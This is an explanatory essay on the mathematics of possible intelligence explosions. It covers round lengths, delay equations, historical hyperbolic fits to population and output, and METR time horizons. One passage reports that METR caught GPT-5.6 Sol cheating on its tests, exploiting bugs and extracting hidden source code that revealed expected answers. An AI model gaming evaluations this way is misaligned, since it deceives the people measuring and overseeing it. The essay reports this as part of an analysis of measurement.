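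The table shows how the outcome depends on the length of the shortest possible round.

| Shortest possible round | Multiple of starting speed at month 48 | At month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | No finite value | Undefined |
| 1 day | 2,048 | About 10^113 |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 |

If each step takes at least one day, there is no singularity, but growth is still so fast that some other limit would have to stop it within the year. A minimum of one year per step leaves little of the explosion.

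These figures assume that faster computers shorten the whole round until it reaches the minimum. If each round instead contains a month of work that computers can't speed up, that month slows even the early rounds. If the first round consists of 23 months that shrink with computer speed and one month that doesn't, the rounds take 24, 12.5, 6.75 and about 3.9 months, and by month 48 speed has multiplied by 16 instead of 64.

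In practice, the minimum time a round of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates decades for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. He estimates months for better pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model, and seconds for better scaffolds, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, likewise find the shortest delays in software, where each round requires training new models, and the longest in chip production, where each round requires building new factories. They add that if software improvements can't sustain an explosion alone, software and chip technology together still might. That explosion would depend on slower rounds than one driven by software alone.

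Engineers could greatly shorten some of these rounds. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose work Ord discusses, considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors. If the first round took three months and each later round took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that this could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach some limit, though he has no general proof that every useful kind of round has a minimum length. Anyone who predicts a literal singularity still has to explain how a complete round of improvement could take less than a second, then less than a microsecond, and so on without end.

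### Generation time and doubling time

People who follow AI progress usually report doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain. The doubling time is the length of a round divided by the number of doublings in it, so a round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

A falling doubling time is a poor guide to whether a singularity is coming. In the yearly version of the square law, where A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1. It keeps falling towards zero, but there is no singularity because every round takes a full year.

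Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check. These reports would show whether progress was speeding up because rounds were getting shorter or because each round achieved more, but not how short the rounds would eventually become.

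### Overlapping projects

AI companies start new projects before earlier ones finish. If twelve teams each take a year to build a model and start a month apart, a new model appears every month. With enough teams, a new model could appear every hour, and the steps would look like a smooth curve. The singularity of the continuous equations might then seem to return.

It doesn't, if each model reflects only the capabilities available when its team began. The time between releases has shrunk to an hour, but an improvement still takes a year to contribute to the next one. Ord represents continuous improvement with a delay by making the growth rate depend on the value of A a fixed time T earlier:

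dA/dt = f(A(t − T)).

For the first T years, the right-hand side depends only on values of A from before the start. Those values are finite, so A stays finite throughout that period. The same reasoning applies to each later period of T years, so A is finite at every later time. With f(A) = A², a delay of one year and A equal to 1 until the start, A rises to 2 by the end of the first year and about 4.3 by the end of the second. Without the delay, it would reach infinity at the end of the first year.

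A harder case is a team that adopts better tools halfway through a project. Some improvements then help almost immediately, while others still take a year. One way to model this is

dA/dt = A(t) × A(t − T),

which would be the square law if T were zero. Over any period of length T, the delayed factor stays below some finite number M, so A grows no faster than an exponential with growth rate M. It is still finite when the next period begins. Immediate feedback restores the singularity only if it is strong enough to satisfy the blow-up condition without help from the delayed part. If dA/dt were A(t)² plus a delayed term, for example, the square would be enough.

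The dispute is about whether the quickest kinds of improvement can sustain an explosion without the slower ones. Ord doubts they can, because he expects an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same. This is a judgement about AI research and could be wrong, for instance if a system learned to make large, repeated improvements to its own weights in minutes. Even then, a singularity would require the time each improvement takes to shrink towards zero.

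### From human speed to machine speed

In Ord's own account, an intelligence explosion begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential for a while. Once generation times are about as short as they can get, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it eventually levels off as A approaches some ceiling.

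The machine-speed exponential depends on each round multiplying A by the same factor. Ord considers this assumption quite plausible, but it does not follow from his theorem. If each round added a fixed amount, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear, and if the gains followed the square law, it would be double-exponential.

Even a modest change in the curve's shape can have serious consequences. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no other change to the curve, each year would bring a decade of human-only progress. With a minimum round of one month, growth in the earlier example speeds up much more, from 41% a year to a 4,096-fold annual increase.

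The slowdown would also be hard to predict. The first five doublings in that example exactly fit a singularity at month 48. The first sign of a minimum generation time is that the sixth doubling finishes about a week late.

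## Curves fitted to history that gave a date for infinity

A hyperbola can be fitted to a long record of growth to find the date at which the curve becomes infinite. In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois fitted one to world population and got Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that growth slows as a population fills its environment, because its members compete for food and space. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles but suggested that people might be different. People communicate, so they can form coalitions, and a large enough coalition resembles a single player in a game against nature. Each additional member might then make life easier for the others. The paper therefore assumed that productivity, its term for births minus deaths per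 person, is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, as in the square law.

To find k and the other constants, they searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped any that seemed to be copies of one another and kept the 1958 figure out of the calculation. The best fit was

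N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990,

where t is the year. The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. The authors gave margins of 5.5 years for the date, 0.14 × 10^11 for the constant on top and 0.009 for the exponent. A margin of 5.5 years can't pick out a Friday in November, so the exact day was a joke.

The infinite population wasn't a serious forecast either. The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity on the stated date if it keeps growing as it has for two millennia. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not expect this to happen and was using the equation to argue for birth control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady, which would have meant families of slightly more than two children.

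The paper also runs the formula backwards. This gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning for very small populations. This is reasonable, but it means the formula holds only over a limited range, and the estimates don't show how far into the future that range extends.

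### What happened to the population

The table compares the formula with rounded figures for the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | No finite value | About 8.3 |

The last figure is a short extrapolation. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and has been growing by roughly 70 million a year.

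For more than three decades after 1960, the formula looked too cautious. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the main exchanges. *Science* printed several letters about the article in 1961, and its authors followed with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" in 1962. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from an assumption, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The 1960 article's conditional subtitle makes its calculation a projection. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby published a note there titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

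The population was still ahead of the curve in 1987, but it was already growing more slowly than the formula required. Under the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it was 1.5% in 1960 and should have reached 2.5% by 1987. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). From 1980 onwards, the formula required faster growth than the world has ever had. The population stayed ahead until the mid-1990s only because it had grown faster in the 1960s than the formula required. Comparing totals therefore reveals the failure about fifteen years later than comparing growth rates does.

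The formula would have failed even if nobody had chosen to have fewer children. A population on this curve doubles in about half the time remaining before the singularity. Eighteen months before the date, it would have to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The equation also leaves out the years children take to grow up and have children of their own. Continuous models of AI research that leave out generation time have the same defect.

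### Exponential, then hyperbolic, then neither

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1/N instead of N, because a hyperbola with exponent 1 then becomes a straight line and departures from it are easy to see. He also explains that the day von Foerster chose was his own birthday.

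He finds that growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, when the population took 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. It then sped up gradually, following

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C,

where T and C are constants. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N increases, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. Around 1700 the constants changed, and the N² term became about four times as strong. From then until 2000 the population followed a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030, close to the 1960 date. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, partly because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population over those three centuries. That is plausible, but the two would also have risen together if better technology had driven both.

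After 2000 the plot of 1/N bends away from the line. To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaces the time remaining, t* − t, with √((t* − t)² + 32²), which never falls to zero. The new formula predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This part of his analysis is much weaker. The formula is almost symmetrical around 2030, so the predicted decline nearly mirrors the earlier rise, and it uses no data on births or deaths. At the present pace, the population passed the predicted peak of 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

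Other projections of world population give very different peaks. The United Nations' 2024 projections, calculated from births and deaths, put the peak in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw et al. (2026) fit a model in which growth slows as population rises, and project a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. Researchers agree that hyperbolic growth is over, but the earlier hyperbola helps little in predicting what comes next.

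### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that people raise each other's productivity but had not explained how. The economist Michael Kremer offered a mechanism in 1993. Each person has some chance of having a useful idea, which everyone can then use. A larger population therefore improves its technology faster. Better technology produces more food, which supports a larger population.

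A simple version shows why this leads to the square law. Let A be technology and P population, and suppose a fixed amount of land produces output A√P. Output per person is then A/√P, which falls as population grows. If people have children until output per person falls to subsistence, P must be proportional to A², so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 2% more people. If ideas arrive in proportion to population, the growth rate of A is proportional to P. The growth rate of P is twice that of A, so it is also proportional to P, and dP/dt is proportional to P².

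Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. In data up to 1960, he found that the growth rate rose as the 1.22 power of population, according to Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. This gives an exponent r of 2.22, well above the threshold of 1.

Whether growth ends in a singularity also depends on the choice of equations, even when models share the same account of how people and ideas interact. Kremer had adapted a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which people and technology also increase each other's growth. Lee made the growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so his solutions are double exponentials and stay finite at every date.

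The link from output to population failed, and extra output now mostly raises incomes. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, although the world had become far richer. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that modern technology increases the demand for educated workers, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each.

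Without that link, the feedback loop is broken. If population is constant in the simple model, technology grows at a constant percentage rate, or more slowly if ideas also get harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman, concludes that the most plausible models of this kind are consistent with growth not having sped up since 1880. The same models allow super-exponential growth if more output once again leads to more people. In the equations for AI research that Ord analyses, better technology directly supplies more researchers, which closes the loop in another way. Whether this feedback is strong enough for super-exponential growth depends on AI, so it can't be determined from population history.

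### World output and the year 2047

Roodman studied the value of everything the world produces, instead of population. Output remains a better candidate for hyperbolic growth because people kept getting richer after they began having fewer children. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings probably took millennia.

Earlier work had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the deviations as errors. Roodman wanted a model in which a plague or a lucky invention changes everything that comes after it. In outline, his equation is

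growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is world output, s and B set the strength of the feedback, and δ is a constant that allows for depreciation. New shocks arrive at every moment and feed into later growth. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so r is 1.55.

Roodman then plotted twenty runs of the model from its starting point in 10,000 BCE. In one run output explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. When he starts the model from actual output in 2019, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make a singularity merely possible rather than almost certain. The median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

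These probabilities assume that the model is right, and Roodman gives several reasons to doubt it. He fitted it to the data before each date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Relative to the predictions, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and every figure since 1990 was low. Without the shocks and the tiny depreciation term, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled in 19 years, which is growth of only 3.7% a year.

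The early data are another weakness. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. For many dates before 1500, he had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death is thought to have made surviving Europeans richer. Population figures for earlier dates are worse. One published estimate put the human population of more than half a million years ago at 0.5 million, but Roodman got 9.65 million when he redid the arithmetic from the same inputs.

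Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on earlier versions of the paper, argued in a 2020 essay that such figures are too speculative to show smooth acceleration over thousands of years. In his view, growth may instead have sped up in a few separate jumps, above all the Industrial Revolution. Hanson had already fitted the history of output with a finite sum of exponentials, which has no singularity, and in which each exponential dominates until a faster one overtakes it.

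Roodman tested for errors in the early data. Lowering or raising all the figures, with the largest changes to the oldest, moved the median date only to 2050 or 2043. The test addresses the possibility that ancient output was generally higher or lower than he assumed, but not Garfinkel's objection, because shifting all the early figures in the same direction barely changes how smooth the series is. The run of high values in the nineteenth century also looks more like a jump than noise around a smooth trend.

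Roodman's best argument for taking the model seriously is theoretical. In standard growth models, growth is steady only if the modeller assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If output feeds back into every input, the economy typically either shrinks or explodes. He therefore thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries needs more explaining than the long acceleration before it. But when he added a natural resource that production uses up, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than recent experience suggests, and he doesn't defend 2047 as a forecast.

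### Why the fitted date moves

The table collects singular dates from the fits described so far, along with several variations that Roodman tried.

| Data | Singular date |
|---|---|
| Population from AD 1 to the 1950s (von Foerster and colleagues) | 2026 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 (Yakovenko) | 3130 |
| Population from 1700 (Yakovenko) | 2030 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (Roodman) | 2047 |
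| The same, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same, ending in 2000, with another economist's output figures | 2022 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (Roodman) | 2175 |

Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 to Roodman's series moved the median date of the singularity from 2031 to 2047, so it was only three years closer after 19 years had passed. That is what one would expect if growth had stopped accelerating and the fitted curve was adjusting only slowly to the change.

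The same data can fit several dates for the singularity. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko reports that all three dates gave decent fits because the exponent changed to compensate, from 0.88 for 2030 to 1.14 for 2050. He rules out 2040 and 2050 only by using figures from after 2000 and assuming his own formula for the peak.

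More precise data from long before the singular date would not help much either. The pure hyperbola, C/(t* − t), and Yakovenko's peaked version of it differ by 0.6% three hundred years before t* and by 5% a century before, both less than the typical 7% error in the 1960 fit. They differ clearly only in the last few decades, when the hyperbola rises towards infinity and the peaked curve approaches its maximum. The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a third curve, which has nearly the same past but levels off at a constant population. A good fit to two thousand years of data is therefore almost no evidence about which of these futures will follow.

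A good fit also does not identify the mechanism. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) obtain the same hyperbola for population by assuming that growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, with no reference to ideas or fossil fuels. Their version with discrete steps has no singularity, as with Ord's rounds of fixed length.

They also fit hyperbolas to two lists of milestones that run from events such as the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy. The fitted rate becomes infinite in 2029 for one list and 2027 for the other. These dates deserve even less weight than the population date, because people know recent history in more detail. A list might therefore include events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between such events shrink in proportion to their age, which produces a hyperbola ending near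 the compiler's lifetime. Someone who made a similar list in 1500 would probably have found a singularity in the sixteenth century.

The most impressive claim for the doomsday equation is that forecasters could have used it centuries earlier. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, given their formula and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They claimed a margin of about 10 years for their own prediction. Much of the improvement comes from the date being closer. The error is about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and von Foerster's group.

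A forecaster in the year 800 would also have needed implausibly good data. The formula implies that the population was then growing by 0.08% a year. If the forecaster had measured 0.06% instead, the predicted date would have moved from 2027 to about 2450. Over two centuries, a population grows by 17% at the higher rate and 13% at the lower one. Modern scholars put the uncertainty in the world population of AD 1 at 75% in either direction.

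The forecaster would also have needed the right formula, which the 1960 calculation assumes he had. Yakovenko's equation for the period before 1700 fits more than eleven thousand years of population history and has its singularity in 3130. Someone who relied on it in 1700 would have been wrong about the next century, because the equation's constants were changing then.

Johansen and Sornette suggest reading a singular date as a sign of an approaching change of regime. This is partly right, since a quantity that can't become infinite must stop following its hyperbola before t*. But the date only sets an upper limit on when the change happens. Population growth peaked in 1968, 58 years before the predicted doomsday and only eight years after the article appeared.

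## Infinite values that depend on the scale of measurement

A population can only be counted in people, but anyone who measures a machine's capability has to choose a scale. That choice affects the shape of the growth curve and can determine whether it has a vertical asymptote.

### The same progress on three scales

The Elo system rates chess players so that a given gap in points always means the same odds of winning. Leaving draws aside, a player 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, and one 800 points ahead has odds of 100 to 1. Suppose a program starts with the same rating as a champion who never improves, and the program gains 50 points a year.

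| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A chess player's Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially and the chance of winning levels off towards 100%. Ord notes that some papers contrast chess, where AI supposedly improves only linearly, with other fields. Those papers could equally have reported exponential progress in chess by using the odds.

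Whether growth is super-exponential also depends on the scale. The growth rate of e^(t²) rises forever, but the growth rate of its logarithm, t², falls. But a quantity with a finite-time singularity still has one on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of A passes any level M when A passes e^M, so if A passes every finite level before t*, log(A) does too. For example, the hyperbola 1/(t* − t) becomes −log(t* − t), which also goes to infinity at t*. These are the curves for f(A) = A² and f(A) = e^A in the earlier table of growth laws, so those two laws can describe the same events on different scales.

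Measuring A on a bounded scale removes the singularity. Let B = A/(1 + A). Then B is 0.5 when A is 1 and 0.999 when A is 999, and it approaches 1 as A goes to infinity. If A = 1/(t* − t), then B = 1/(1 + t* − t), which rises smoothly to 1 at t*.

### Infinite time between failures

Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose a machine does one task an hour and fails at 10% of them, so that it averages 10 hours between failures. Its engineers then reduce the failure rate by two percentage points a year. Reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over five years, while the mean time between failures goes from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite at the end of year 5. After t years it is 50/(5 − t) hours, an exact hyperbola, which gives about 18,000 hours on the day before the singularity. The infinite value means only that the machine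 has stopped failing, which is a finite 100% when measured as reliability.

The singularity depends on the failure rate reaching zero. If the engineers halved the failure rate every year instead, the mean time between failures would double every year but never become infinite. No finite test can confirm that the rate is zero. A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 in a row.

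This kind of singularity can occur even if improvement comes in discrete steps. Earlier, rounds of fixed length ruled out a singularity because each round added only a finite amount. Here, a single repair could reduce the failure rate from 2% per hour to zero, which would increase the mean time between failures from 50 hours to infinity.

Physicists call a singularity a "coordinate singularity" when it comes from the way people describe something. Longitude has one at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet, although the ice there is like the ice nearby. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that other coordinates remove it. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre, so Ord calls it essential. (Mathematicians use "essential singularity" differently, for functions like sin(1/x).)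 Ord suggests making the same distinction for AI, and classes the infinite time between failures as a coordinate singularity.

The distinction is harder to apply to technology than to black holes. Physicists can calculate measures of space-time curvature that don't depend on the coordinates. These stay finite at the horizon but grow without limit towards the centre. Nobody has an equivalent for technology, and a scale such as A/(1 + A) can hide any singularity. Anyone who considers a technological singularity essential therefore has to argue that the unbounded scale measures something important. That would be easy if A were the number of useful inventions per year, but harder for some popular measures of AI.

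### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results, as Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The curve falls from nearly 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

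In a simple form of this curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a person t hours are (H/t)^b, where H is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has odds of 8 to 1 on a one-hour task, even odds on an eight-hour task and odds of 1 to 8 on a 64-hour task. This is the Elo formula with tasks as opponents and log(H) as the model's rating, so exponential growth in the horizon is linear growth in the rating.

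The horizon can become infinite if the curve flattens. In the table, the odds on one-hour tasks stay at 8 to 1 while b falls to zero.

| Steepness b | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 64-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 8 hours |
| 0.5 | 89% | 50% | 64 hours |
| 0.25 | 89% | 74% | 4,096 hours |
| 0.1 | 89% | 84% | About 1 billion hours |
| 0 | 89% | 89% | Infinite |

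The model in the last row still fails at one task in nine, and is no better at one-hour tasks than the model in the first row, but its success rate no longer falls as tasks get longer. This is a coordinate singularity, because success rates stay finite throughout. Lifland expects the real curves to flatten eventually, but says that this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

### Recent measurements

METR measured a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used.

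The next model showed how unreliable they could be. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks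 and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

If horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. The estimates differ so much partly because a few long tasks determine the upper part of the curve, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of them. The scale magnifies such uncertainty because, when the curve is nearly flat, a slight change in its steepness moves the crossing point a long way, as in the lower rows of the table.

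METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks extend the scale, but their lengths are estimates, so the upper end of the scale is less reliable than the part based on timing real people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

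### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within about three years. To estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers, the group extrapolated METR's 80% horizon. It gave a 45% probability to exponential growth and 45% to super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

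On that curve, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

S = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9^(n−1)).

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original cancels all the terms except the first and last, leaving 0.1 × S = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n), so S = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n). Ten doublings take 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours. Twenty doublings take 39.5 months and bring it to about 130 years of full-time work, and infinitely many take 45 months. In general, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after T₀/(1 − d). With d = 0.9, the curve is a hyperbola equivalent to the power law with r of about 1.15.

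The forecasters extended the curve only to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at 10 years and his co-forecaster at 1.5 months. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, it would reach those two thresholds more than two years apart. On the super-exponential curve, it reaches them less than eight months apart. A large disagreement about the threshold therefore matters much less when the curve is approaching an asymptote.

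The most detailed criticism came from the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), who pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the formula for the singular date does not include the starting horizon. A horizon that started at a nanosecond would therefore become infinite on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. When a Reddit user changed the starting value in the group's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

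AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do, whatever the date. This is fair, since the formula for power laws, t* = 1/((r − 1)g), also leaves out the starting value, which g already contains. Changing the horizon while keeping g fixed means switching to a different growth law. But the reply also shows how little of the past the curve can describe. Extended backwards from 15 minutes in 2025, the curve reaches 15 nanoseconds in the 1860s, and the response says that such short horizons may have no meaning.

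Titotal's objection about the data is harder to answer. Two super-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. One curve, in which each doubling took less time than the last, became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. Fits to population history had the same weakness. The group agreed that many curves fit the data and said its case for super-exponential growth rests mainly on conceptual arguments. It also corrected several errors that titotal and another critic found. These corrections, with some smaller changes, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

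### Can a time horizon be infinite?

Titotal doubted that an infinite horizon makes sense. Taken literally, it seems to involve tasks that a person could finish only with infinite time, yet a person could accomplish a great deal in an unimaginably long but finite time.

The AI Futures Project replied that the horizon measures AI against people, not against the intrinsic difficulty of tasks. An infinite 80% horizon requires an AI to succeed at least 80% of the time at every length of task that people can complete, but it doesn't require any task to be infinitely long. METR made the same argument in its original paper, which the reply quotes. If such an AI ever exists, its horizon is infinite by definition, and the long-term trend must have been faster than exponential.

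This is valid, but it doesn't show that each doubling will be quicker than the last. The horizon could grow exponentially until one new model removed the remaining drop in success on long tasks, just as the repair eliminated the last failures. The group considers such a sudden change conceivable but unlikely. It expects planning and error correction to account for more of the difficulty as tasks get longer. Since these skills help with many kinds of task, it thinks later doublings should be easier. Titotal was sceptical, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

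The group also considers a human programmer sped up 100 times. If an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of completing some task in the time available, the faster one could make 100 attempts and would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This holds only if the attempts are independent and the programmer recognises success. Neither is guaranteed. For example, someone who lacks a necessary idea may fail all 100 times.

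In the group's later model, the horizon still becomes infinite, but at a certain level of effective compute rather than on a fixed date. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. In the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon requires 0.92 times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 times as many tenfold increases as the first doubling requires. If growth in effective compute slowed, the horizon would become infinite later, and if it stopped early enough, the horizon would remain finite.

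The fraction is uncertain. In AXRP's interview, Lifland now gives super-exponential growth a probability of about 90%, but includes fractions as high as 0.99, which would multiply the requirement for the first doubling by 100 instead of 12.5. Judging the difficulty of doublings from his own programming experience, he got a fraction of about 0.93 by comparing hours with weeks, but 0.7 by comparing weeks with years, which would reduce the multiple to 3.3. He kept a single fraction for simplicity and calls the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations.

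### What an infinite horizon would show

An AI with an infinite horizon could complete software projects of any length that people can manage, at whatever success rate the measure required. That would be a huge achievement, but the AI might still be slow, because a horizon measures how long tasks would take people rather than the AI, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The AI Futures Project also requires the AI to be at least as fast as a typical human programmer, but an AI that only just met this requirement could still take a century to finish a project that would take people a century. Ord therefore doubts that an infinite horizon would shorten the generation times in AI research much, and these would have to approach zero for a literal singularity.

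The AI would not have to be reliable either. The model in the last row of the earlier table has infinite horizons at both 50% and 80% success, but it succeeds less than 95% of the time at every task length. Ord describes an infinite horizon as perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, which is stronger than the definition requires.

The result might not extend to other work, either. Ord points out that an AI with an infinite horizon could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and judgement is hard to score automatically. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks already overstate the length of the research tasks AI can handle in practice. He reports that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is some evidence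 that two horizons for the same technology can grow at different rates, so one could become infinite while the other stayed short.

A task's length also doesn't necessarily reflect its difficulty. METR's times come from people who succeeded, and Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, points out that a task only one person in 10,000 can do still counts as a one-hour task if that person finishes it in an hour. Tasks that nobody can do have no human completion time, so they don't appear on the scale. Two AIs could therefore both have infinite horizons even if one could solve much harder problems. Similarly, two chess programs that always beat the human champion both have infinite odds against the champion, but one may be much stronger.

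## How growth in one dimension combines with stagnation in another

If computer chips improve quickly and clinical trials don't, the pace of drug development depends on how easily computing can substitute for trials.

### Three ways of combining two inputs

Let A be the fast-growing input, B the slow one and Y the output, all equal to 1 at the start.

The most restrictive way to combine two dimensions is to take their minimum, Y = min(A, B). If a bicycle needs one frame and one pair of wheels, then 1,000 frames and one pair of wheels make one bicycle.

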